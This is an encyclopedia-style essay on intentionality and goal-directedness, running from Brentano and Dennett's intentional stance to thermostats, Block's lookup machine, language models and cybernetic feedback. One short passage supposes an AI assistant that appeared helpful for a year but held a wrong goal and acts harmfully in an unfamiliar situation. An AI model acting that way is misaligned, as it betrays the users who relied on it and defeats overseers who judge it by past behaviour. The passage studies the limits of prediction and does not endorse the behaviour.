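# Guessing, wanting and pursuing goals without a mind: intentionality and the boundary of intelligence

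## What it means to guess, want or aim at something

People explain one another's behavior by saying what a person believes, guesses, wants or aims at. They use the same words for animals, for machines and occasionally for things nobody would call alive. Philosophers have argued for about a century and a half over when such attributions are true. The argument belongs mostly to the philosophy of mind, with contributions from biology and artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief that it will rain is about the weather.

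Six examples cover the range of things that people say guess, want or aim at something. A ball that starts at the rim of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and settles. A physics teacher might say that it wants to get to the lowest point, but no one in the class would take this literally. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees. Its owner says that it wants the room at 20, or that a draught from the window makes it think the room is colder than it is. A bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, and a biologist says that it is looking for food. A chess program brings up a bishop and a knight, and its opponent says that it is trying to take her queen. A language model, a program that continues text, gives each possible next word a probability. Engineers say that it guesses the next word, and its users often go further and say what it thinks.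 A person at a bus stop believes that the bus is late, guesses that it will be another ten minutes and wants to get home.

Everyone uses the verbs without scare quotes for the person, and almost everyone adds them for the ball. People disagree about the four cases in between, which don't fall into a neat order. Some philosophers say the bacterium has wants because it is alive, but deny that the chess program does, even though it plays better than any human being.

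### Being about something

Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) defines intentionality as aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Medieval Scholastics coined the term from a Latin verb meaning to point or aim, and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the idea in 1874. He wanted a criterion that would separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, and the one he chose was that every mental act has an object. For example, to desire is to desire something, and to judge is to affirm or deny something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* breaks his proposal into three theses: that mental states point at things other than themselves, that those objects have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does.

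Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that when Brentano used the phrase "intentional inexistence" in 1874, he meant existence *in* the mental act. Many readers have instead taken it to be about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Brentano thought that science studies only appearances, and he took the colours and sounds that people perceive to be appearances too, inside the act of perceiving. On this view, the difference between real and unreal objects of thought does not arise. Brentano addressed that difference in 1911, in remarks he added to a reprint of part of his 1874 book, where he wrote that the thinker must exist but that the object of the thought "need not exist at all". Crane is sure that Brentano had changed his mind, but other scholars are not, according to PhilPapers' *Brentano*, a research guide that Uriah Kriegel edits. Either way, the problem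 that philosophers now discuss is the one in the 1911 remarks.

Aboutness is a peculiar relation. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, a person can want a two-ton diamond even if none has ever existed or ever will, whereas nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. She already has the idea of the diamond, so the idea can't be what she wants. Aboutness also depends on how the person thinks of the object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. And a belief with a different object would be a different belief, whereas a man stays the same man when he changes chairs.

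Beliefs can also be wrong. A belief that the shop is open is about the shop even when the shop is shut, just as the word "fire" still means fire when someone shouts it in a theatre where nothing is burning. Smoke means fire in a different sense, which the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, and in that sense it means fire only if there is a fire. Some philosophers hold that something must be able to misrepresent in order to be about anything.

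Intentionality in this sense means being about something, and has little to do with acting on purpose. A woman's fear of a dog is about the dog, though she isn't afraid on purpose. Intentions have intentionality, as do beliefs, hopes and fears, but intentions also play a special part in bringing about actions. Jeremy Bentham used the term to separate intentional actions from other actions, as Encyclopedia.com's article *Intentionality* notes, but Brentano's sense is now the usual one. The two senses are easiest to confuse when using the word "aim". A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but this regular end point does not imply that any state of the ball is about the bottom of the bowl.

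### Belief, desire and guess

Philosophers usually divide a mental state into a content and an attitude to that content. If Ann believes that the bus will come before nine, Ben guesses that it will, and Carla wants it to, they have three different attitudes to the same content. A guess is close to a belief, but a person can guess on evidence she knows is inconclusive, and she need not believe her guess. A sensible person who calls "heads" while a coin is in the air guesses that it will land heads but believes only that it might.

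Philosophers usually separate desire from belief with an example Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Suppose both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine. The detective has made a mistake and ought to correct his list. The shopper's list is fine, and he ought to change what is in the basket. John Searle built on this in 1983, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Beliefs and perceptions have a mind-to-world direction of fit, because they should match the facts. Desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, because the facts should come to match them. A guess is like a belief in this respect, since a guess of heads is wrong if the coin lands tails.

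The two lists can be the same word for word. One is a record and the other a set of instructions, but the difference shows only in what happens when list and basket disagree. This makes direction of fit attractive to anyone who wants to apply it to machines, because it gives them something to observe. A simple electronic thermostat holds a measured temperature and a set temperature. If the room is colder than the setting, the heating runs until the room reaches it. If the measured temperature doesn't match the room, a technician recalibrates the sensor. The set temperature is therefore roughly like the shopper's list, and the measured temperature like the detective's.

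It is less clear how much this proves, because the story of the two lists also relies on the idea of a mistake and of who made it. If it rains at Christmas, someone who believed it would snow and someone who wanted it to snow both face a mismatch, but only the believer got something wrong. Everybody knows what it means for a person in the shop to get something wrong, but saying the same of a box on the wall might mean only that its owner would like it repaired.

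### Original and derived intentionality

A printed sentence is about something too, though nobody thinks it has a mind, so it looks like a counterexample to Brentano's claim that only mental things have intentionality. The common reply is that the sentence's intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from the sentence's users or makers. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a printed line about Napoleon's exile to Elba. The ink is about Napoleon because the line is in a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. Original intentionality belongs to a state in its own right, and people's thoughts are the obvious candidates for having it.

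The thermometer is less simple, since part of what it does doesn't depend on people. The height of the mercury varies with the temperature by natural law, and would do so in an empty house. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's terms, the column carries information about the temperature. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if air pressure also varied with temperature as a matter of law, the column would carry information about pressure too. Nothing in the glass would make the column a measure of one rather than the other. The scale that the makers printed and the use that people have for it make "21" a reading of the room's temperature, and a wrong reading if the room is at 18. On the usual account, the reading therefore has only derived intentionality.

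Dennett and Haugeland extend the case in steps. They start with a computer that contains an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. A naive user might think someone was inside, but the computer is still a tool. A computer with the goal of winning at chess has states that represent the position on the board and processes that explore possible continuations, which sounds more like thought. But the goal came from the programmers, so the computer's intentionality still seems to be derived. Many people have concluded that no artefact could ever have any other kind. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but add that "it is not really an argument".

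An account of what original intentionality requires is missing. Haugeland (1981) had asked for one some years earlier in *Semantic engines*. He reasoned that, divine inspiration aside, original intentionality must depend on how a thing is built and how it tends to behave in its surroundings. A book does nothing with the opinions it contains, which is one reason to credit them to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met counter-evidence, and it is hard to see whose opinions they would be if not the robot's. A critic can answer that such behaviour is only a sign of original intentionality, and possibly a misleading one, but must then explain what original intentionality is. Dennett later rejected any sharp distinction between original and derived intentionality, arguing that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.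 *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues in reply that he fails to show either that human thoughts lack original content or that the distinction is empty.

### What "without a mind" can mean

The word "mind" has at least three meanings. It can mean consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. It can mean the capacity to represent, which is the capacity to have states that are about something. Or it can mean rational agency, the ability to act on one's beliefs in pursuit of what one wants, and to keep those beliefs in rough order by drawing obvious conclusions and removing contradictions.

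Most philosophers treat consciousness and representation as two separate problems. Klawitter's *Intentionality* reports that Searle thought each occurs without the other. A person can be anxious without being anxious about anything, and she also has many beliefs that she is not thinking of. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* disputes that consciousness occurs without representation. It argues that even free-floating anxiety is directed at the person who has it, and that two pains that otherwise feel exactly alike can differ in that one feels as if it is in the left hand and the other in the right. Even if this is correct, it shows at most that consciousness always involves representation, not that representation always involves consciousness, which is the claim that matters for the thermostat and the chess program. The beliefs of a dreamless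 sleeper are better evidence on that question, but they are not decisive, since some philosophers think that even those beliefs are about something only because of their tie to conscious thought.

So "the program guesses without a mind" makes three different claims:

- It may mean that the program guesses and feels nothing, which few people would find shocking.
- It may mean that the program guesses although none of its states is about anything. That comes close to a contradiction, because a guess is always a guess that something is so.
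- It may mean that the program guesses but pursues nothing, as someone might say of a language model that only continues text.

Wanting raises different difficulties from guessing. Many people doubt that something could want without feeling anything, and it is even odder to suppose that something could want with no tendency to pursue anything. Haugeland listed caring, consciousness and original intentionality among the things a clever machine might lack however well it performed. He was unimpressed by confident appeals to consciousness in particular, because he thought that if nobody has much idea what it is, nobody can be sure that understanding requires it or that a sophisticated machine would never have it.

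### Useful, true, and on one side of a line

People arguing about thermostats tend to confuse three questions: whether it is useful to say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, whether it is literally true, and whether a real boundary separates the systems for which such claims are true from all others.

Whether a statement is useful is a separate question from whether it is true. Brentano, in a passage that Crane quotes, compares loose talk of non-existent objects with talk of the sun's rising and setting, which everybody permits for convenience. People can plan their evenings by the time of sunset even though the sun does not literally set. A true statement can also be useless to someone who lacks other knowledge. For example, a spectator who does not know the rules of chess cannot predict a single move from the fact that a grandmaster wants to win.

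Usefulness might still be evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks those who treat talk of beliefs and desires as only a useful instrument why its predictions come out right if it describes nothing real. The sunset suggests part of an answer, since a false description can predict well if it tracks something real, in that case the earth's rotation. But anyone who gives this answer has to say what the real thing is. An engineer can do this for a thermostat by pointing to the sensor and the switch. Nobody can yet do it in any detail for a person, and the real thing might turn out to be beliefs and desires.

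In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if people do it conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what they know about its state. The first claim is about truth and the second is about usefulness, so someone could accept the second and deny the first.

Even if the person really wants to get home and the ball really wants nothing, there may be no line between them worth looking for, just as some people are tall and others are not, but nobody looks for the exact height at which tallness begins. Or there may be a real difference with a blurred edge. The line around systems that want things also need not match the line around intelligent ones, since a bacterium might want sugar without having any intelligence.

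Four views have shaped most of the debate. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. A second view is that a system has a goal if it keeps reaching the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. A third requires the system to have inner states that can misrepresent the world. The fourth holds that only conscious beings, or only living ones, can mean or want anything.

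## Treating a system as an agent because it predicts well

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three methods, which he called stances, for predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the player works out the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to try it. People mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, such as when a machine won't run because it is unplugged. From the design stance, the player relies on how the machine is meant to work. If she has a copy of the program, she can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the computer's move, as long as the machine doesn't malfunction.

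By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own programmers to predict from their design. Opponents did better to work out the best move, given the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate, and to expect the program to make it. This strategy, called the intentional stance, is riskier than the design stance because it assumes not only that the program works as its designers intended but also that they designed it well. It requires no knowledge of the code, though it gives little help to a player who is too weak to find the best move.

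Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the method into steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, she works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predicts that the system will do it. Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. It ought to believe that both are there, want the cheese and want to avoid the cat, so even someone who has never studied mice can predict that it will go right.

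The predictions depend heavily on what a system "ought" to believe and want, and Dennett gives rules for deciding this. The predictor should credit the system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within its reach. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a usually reliable friend having told the believer something untrue. People's basic desires are for things like survival, food and comfort, and most of their other desires are for means to these. The predictor begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate as the system makes mistakes. Even then she often can't single out one action, but she can narrow the options. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

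### From useful to true

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance was useful. He thought it did not matter whether the chess computer really had beliefs, because a player who talks about its beliefs will predict the same moves as one who talks about its stored information. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. Most of the objections are to this second claim.

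Dennett himself raised an obvious objection. We could treat a lectern in a lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay put. If this makes the lectern a believer, everything is a believer. Dennett answers that treating the lectern as an agent does not improve the prediction, because everybody already knew it would stay where it was and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The ball in the bowl fails to qualify as an agent for a similar reason, since anyone who knows about gravity and friction can already predict where it will stop.

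Two examples from the 1971 paper show how attributing beliefs and desires can improve predictions. Suppose a psychologist trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, and then moves the bar an inch further away. Dennett expects the mouse to take a fifth step, because it wants the food. If it had only learned a sequence of movements, it would poke its nose into empty air. Or suppose she trains a man to press the button under the longer of two lines, and then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. He will press the button under the line that looks longer. A rule about the real lengths can't predict this, because his choice depends on which line he believes is longer.

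The answer to the lectern raises a problem. If a system has beliefs only when people learn more by taking the intentional stance than they could otherwise know, then whether it has beliefs seems to depend on how much they know. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who knew physics so well that they could predict every human movement particle by particle. They would understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats, and would have no use for the intentional stance, but it would be absurd to conclude that people have no beliefs.

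Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement and still not understand what is going on. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He or a colleague could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. The Martians would miss what all these different movements have in common. Similarly, someone who thinks an engine needs one particular spark plug doesn't understand the engine.

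Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman's husband telephones to say that he is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human hears her side of the call and predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating everything that will happen on the road, including a near collision at a junction five miles away. To him the human's success looks like magic. Dennett concludes that people may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

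The Martian example is a good answer to the charge that belief is in the eye of the beholder. It does less to show that the pattern the Martians miss is a pattern of *beliefs*. A critic could accept everything about the broker and the telephone call and still say that having a belief involves something further, which happens to produce the pattern in people. Dennett thinks there is nothing further, and most of his critics disagree.

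### Short descriptions of noisy data

The argument depends on an account of what makes a pattern real, which Dennett (1991) gives in *Real Patterns*. He had a computer print ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. He then had it misprint some of the dots at random, with the proportion varying between pictures. One way to send such a picture is to list every dot. Each dot is black or white and takes one bit, so the list takes 900 bits. Another way is to send the rule for the bars, followed by a list of exceptions.

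How much this saves depends on the noise. The rule takes a few dozen bits. If one dot in a hundred is wrong there are nine exceptions, and since ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, the exceptions take no more than 90. An efficient code, which describes the exceptions together instead of one by one, does better:

| Share of dots misprinted | Number of exceptions | Bits for the exceptions, in an efficient code |
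|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 70 |
| 10% | 90 | about 420 |
| 25% | 225 | about 730 |
| 33% | 297 | about 820 |
| 50% | 450 | about 900 |

With a quarter of the dots wrong, the rule plus its exceptions is still shorter than the full list. With half of them wrong, the picture is pure noise and no description is shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The bars would be just as real to creatures whose eyes could not pick them out. Martínez and a co-author later derived a simpler criterion in the same tradition from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data.

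On this view, people's behaviour is like the dots. Beliefs and desires give a short description of it, with exceptions when people are tired, forgetful or confused. The description can work even if beliefs are not separate objects in the brain. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity, which can't be found by cutting an object open.

Daniel Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It uses a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone can calculate the future of the grid perfectly from this rule. Mathematicians have also proved that some arrangements of cells work as a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. One estimate is that such a machine would need about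 ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

The Game of Life serves the same purpose as the Martian example without relying on science fiction. Everything about the grid is known, including its physics, but describing it in terms of chess still saves an enormous amount of work. The value of that description therefore can't come only from people's ignorance of the underlying physics.

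Dennett accepts that, on his view, two observers may find different patterns in the same data and dismiss different parts as noise. He imagines that Brown and Jones each use a scheme of beliefs and desires to predict what a woman called Ella will do. The two schemes mostly agree and do equally well over the years, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's doesn't. If she does kill herself, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett says there need be no deeper fact that settles which scheme gives Ella's real beliefs. Many people will find this hard to accept about a matter so grave. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that there are infinitely many ways to divide data into pattern and noise, so that if any pattern is real then all of them are. Dennett can at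 least exclude the useless patterns by testing whether people can make money betting on them, and he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

### The thermostat

In a 1979 paper, McCarthy considered a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He ascribed no others, not even beliefs about its own beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. By these standards, ascribing beliefs to the thermostat is legitimate but unnecessary, because people understand thermostats well without doing so. McCarthy still wanted to ascribe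 them, because a simple case makes it easier to see what ascribing a belief involves.

The difficulty lies in the first of his conditions. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold implies only that a switch is closed. Saying it of a person implies much more, for example that she will probably put on a jumper, complain if someone opens a window and say yes if asked whether she is cold.

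Dennett similarly points out that the thermostat's control mechanism would regulate the water level or the speed if someone fastened it to a water tank or a train, so nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. He then imagines giving the device an eye that can pick out shivering people and an ear through which someone can tell it how cold it is. It can also infer that it is probably somewhere cold from the fact that it is in Winnipeg in December, and it buys its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to install the device anywhere else without its detecting the change, until practically only one interpretation of its states makes sense. The difference between this machine and the original is very large, but Dennett sees it as one of degree, with no point at which real belief begins.

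The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who counts himself an ally of Dennett's, thinks this standard counts too many systems as having beliefs and goals. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that one simple generalisation covers everything the thermostat does: its switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70. Because this explains the behaviour without mentioning goals or beliefs, he argues, the account in terms of goals and beliefs is false as well as unnecessary. He proposes a "unity condition", by which a system genuinely has thoughts and wants only if a single account of what it wants and thinks covers some range of its behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers.

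An animal that hunts for food usually meets this condition. It may run, dig, swim or keep still, and it may do so because of a sight, a smell or a sound. The only thing these episodes share is that the animal does what it thinks will get it food. This lets an observer make predictions she otherwise could not, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) contrasts such an animal with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One trigger and one movement explain all of this behaviour, so there is no reason to say that the creature wants anything. A bacterium that swam towards sugar by one such mechanism would fail the condition for the same reason.

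Donald Davidson took Bennett's view to mean that an animal could lose its wants because of a discovery in a laboratory. Bennett replies that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone has found it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett answers that if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, few people would feel strongly that the creature wants to catch flies. If it responds to many different clues with the same movement, it meets Bennett's condition after all. He also allows that meeting the condition is a matter of degree.

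Bennett's condition improves on Dennett's test in one respect, because the number of mechanisms behind an animal's behaviour doesn't depend on who is watching, whereas "predictive gain" leaves open whose predictions should improve. The number does depend on how one counts mechanisms, and counting them is easy for a thermostat but much harder for a computer program.

### The same behaviour from a different inside

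In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) makes two complaints. One is that someone using Dennett's method attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, but people often have others. A woman who knows that her train leaves at 5:50 and that the station is twenty minutes away may still set off at 5:40, too late to catch it. Dennett's method starts by assuming she would not make this mistake and then makes allowances. Stich thinks much of Dennett's theory is close to being true, but he wants to remove what he calls its "infatuation with idealized rationality".

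Dennett had already conceded that the intentional stance becomes more cumbersome as irrationalities accumulate, and that the predictor eventually has to fall back on the design stance. But ordinary psychology seems to handle irrationality better than this implies. A teacher who knows her pupils can predict which of them will forget to carry the one, and she thinks of this as knowing what they believe about addition. She doesn't start from an ideal pupil and adjust for their mistakes. So Stich is probably right that people's ordinary idea of belief involves less rationality than Dennett's does, though his objection doesn't make prediction any less important.

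The other complaint is that the theory doesn't describe what goes on inside a system. Stich uses Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that copy a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as you like. Sally gives the same responses using quite different computations, though her timing and mistakes may differ. All three behave alike at the level of ordinary action, so the intentional stance gives them all the same beliefs. Dennett considers this an advantage, because it means that no discovery about the brain could show that people have no beliefs, but Stich takes it as a sign that Dennett's "beliefs" are convenient fictions.

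Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) turned this worry into a counterexample. In his example, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour and store them all in a machine. The machine only looks up what the person has typed so far and prints the next line of a stored conversation that begins that way. Its answers are as sensible as the programmers were. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

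Defenders of Dennett reply that no such machine could exist. If the person types 1,000 characters, and each could sensibly be followed by either of two others on average, the table would need about 10³⁰¹ entries. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that held an hour's sensible conversation would have to work out its answers in a way that needs far less storage. Dennett emphasises this "combinatorial explosion". He thinks that a definition of belief that mentions only behaviour still severely limits what a believer can be like inside.

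The machine easily passes Bennett's condition if each table entry is counted separately, because there are a vast number of entries and all they have in common is that each is a sensible thing to say. The condition might seem to exclude the machine if looking up a string and printing the next one is counted as a single mechanism.

Block's machine, which only looks up its answers, is a serious problem for defining a believer as anything predictable from the intentional stance. Under that definition the machine would be a believer, even though nobody could build it. But the stance still works as a guide to actual machines, because any that behave this well must be doing something other than looking up answers.

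### Evidence of agency instead of a definition

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on this distinction. He worries that Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend on the observer, so he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but does not make them able to drive. Physicists likewise accept that gravity exists because it explains so much, without supposing that gravity consists in their explanations.

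List applies the idea to AI, arguing that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents because a description of their algorithms alone would not capture what they can do. A program's mechanical steps do not count against this, since a person consists of mechanical cells. He treats both beliefs and desires as representations, which differ in their direction of fit. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose between and controls what it does through its own intentional states. He leaves open whether any current system has free will.

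List considers the objection that a language model has no stable beliefs, because it may answer the same question differently for different users and only produces text that statistically fits its input. He replies that a system trained to predict text may well develop internal states that work as beliefs, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether it does is largely an empirical question. He cites 2023 work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models represented places and dates consistently, and that some individual artificial neurons tracked them.

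Evidence of this kind could distinguish a real system from Block's machine, which contains only stored conversations. However, it is more relevant to belief than to desire, because a model could represent the world very accurately and have no desires. List also treats the success of the stance only as evidence, so he has to say what it is evidence for. That requires an account of what makes an internal state a representation, which Dennett's definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

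### Whether the success will last

Suppose an AI assistant has behaved for a year exactly as if it wanted to help its users, and someone now has to predict what it will do in a situation unlike any it has met. If calling it an agent means only that the intentional stance has predicted it well, then the label gives no reason to expect the stance to work there too. Arguments about the dangers of AI often start from the claim that a system with the wrong goal will one day do something harmful that it has never done before, and successful past predictions can't support that claim by themselves.

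One reply is to call a system an agent only if treating it as one would also predict its behavior in new situations. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether a system meets it from past behavior alone. They also need to know something about how the system works or how it came to be that way.

Dennett distinguishes how the intentional strategy works from why it works. An engineer can fully explain why it works for a thermostat. For people, the short answer is that natural selection designed them to believe and want roughly what they should, which he thinks is true but "strikingly uninformative". A longer answer would require knowing how the brain does this, and nobody did. He thought the idea that the brain contains something like sentences was worth pursuing, because no one had thought of another way to avoid a combinatorial explosion. But he warned that the idea was far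 from certain.

Evolution gives some reason to trust the intentional stance with people, since humans have faced new situations for a very long time and those who handled them badly left fewer descendants. An AI system is instead the product of training, which favours whatever produces good results on the training examples. Several quite different internal processes might do that and then produce different results on a new example.

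### Seeing minds where there are none

People may also attribute beliefs and desires because they can hardly help it. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published a study in which 34 undergraduates watched a silent film of about two and a half minutes and wrote down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

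Nobody thinks the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film wanted anything, but the viewers did see a real pattern in the movements. Someone who sees the large triangle as chasing the disc can probably predict the next few seconds better than someone who sees only shapes. The pattern came from Heider and Simmel, who arranged the movements.

Language models learn from text that is full of people's beliefs and wants. This may be why a reader can predict a model's output well by treating it as the words of someone with a point of view. The model may have acquired beliefs of its own by learning to imitate people who have them, or it may only reproduce patterns in their writing, and good predictions are compatible with both.

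Surveys can reveal something about the people who answer them, but they can't settle which of these views is right. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 people to rate a language model's capacity for consciousness and other mental states. The participants then made decisions that they could revise after seeing a model's advice. Those who attributed more intelligence to the model took more of its advice, while those who attributed more capacity for experience, such as emotion, took somewhat less. So people judge a chatbot's mental capacities separately, and what they attribute to it correlates with how they treat it. According to List, other surveys suggest that the public is broadly unwilling to say that AI systems have free will.

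These answers would stay the same if the model's inner workings were replaced by others that gave the same replies. Likewise, viewers of Heider and Simmel's film would have written the same stories whatever had moved the shapes. Learning about the system itself requires interfering with it. If they had blocked the gap in the rectangle with a piece of card, the large triangle would have slid straight through it on the next showing because its path was fixed, whereas a person chasing someone would have looked for another way in.

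## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers and engineers have tried to define goal pursuit without referring to minds or to anyone who predicts what the system will do. On their view, goal pursuit depends on which outcome the system keeps reaching, so the system can be made of anything and need not think.

The view took its modern form during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

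### Correcting errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs. They call behaviour purposeful if people can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A roulette wheel isn't purposeful, because it is designed to favour no outcome. Nor is a clock, which runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, or a gun, which someone can fire at random. They admit that this definition is vague. Their more precise idea is negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does.

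A thermostat shows how negative feedback works. If the setting is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the gap turns the heating on. The heating then raises the temperature at the sensor until the gap is gone. Positive feedback adds to a signal instead of correcting it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a torpedo that homes in on its target. Such a torpedo might have a microphone on each side. If the ship's engines sound louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the two sides match. If the ship changes course, the sides no longer match and the rudder moves again. Machines like this can also overcorrect. If one turns too far, the error on the other side is larger than before and causes a larger correction, so the machine swings more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues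 noticed the same pattern in people with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, his hand swings more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement, a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

Some purposeful movements are planned in advance, without continuous correction. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its course by sight, so it has to aim beforehand. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought the same was true of much human movement. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, so a woman who reaches for a ringing telephone must plan in advance where her hand will slow down, as Minsky (2005) points out in *Common Sense*. Animals also differ in how much they predict. An amoeba merely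 follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

The torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it now, so this account avoids the traditional objection that explaining things by their purposes requires the future to influence the present.

### Targets that aren't there

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the essay's definitions made almost everything purposeful. He first noted that, because the essay defines behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also noted that the essay does not specify what kind of "correlation" with another object counts as a goal, and he took this to mean any relation between the two. But everything ends up in some relation to something, as when a slate falls off a roof onto the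 pavement or a clock happens to break down at midnight.

Requiring negative feedback excludes the slate and the clock, since neither corrects its course in response to error. It doesn't answer Taylor's other objection, about targets that are missing or don't exist. Someone can spend an afternoon looking for a key that fell down a drain that morning, and explorers looked for El Dorado, which never existed. Neither target sends the searcher signals that could guide the search. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. He thinks such cases show that goal-directedness can't be defined by feedback alone.

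*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to criticism of their earlier paper, argues that if purpose is to be a scientific idea, people must be able to recognise it from what a thing does, without speculating about its insides. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded that purposefulness comes in degrees, and that judgements of it depend partly on the observer's own aims. This is a large concession, because the behavioural view had seemed to make goals independent of the observer.

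Taylor proposed instead that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and believes, perhaps without having thought about it, that the behaviour will bring it about. This handles the El Dorado case, since people can desire what doesn't exist. But it takes belief and desire for granted, so it doesn't help determine whether a torpedo has them. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, later observed that the critics had mostly attacked the refusal to look inside the system and the use of the word "teleological", and that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition.

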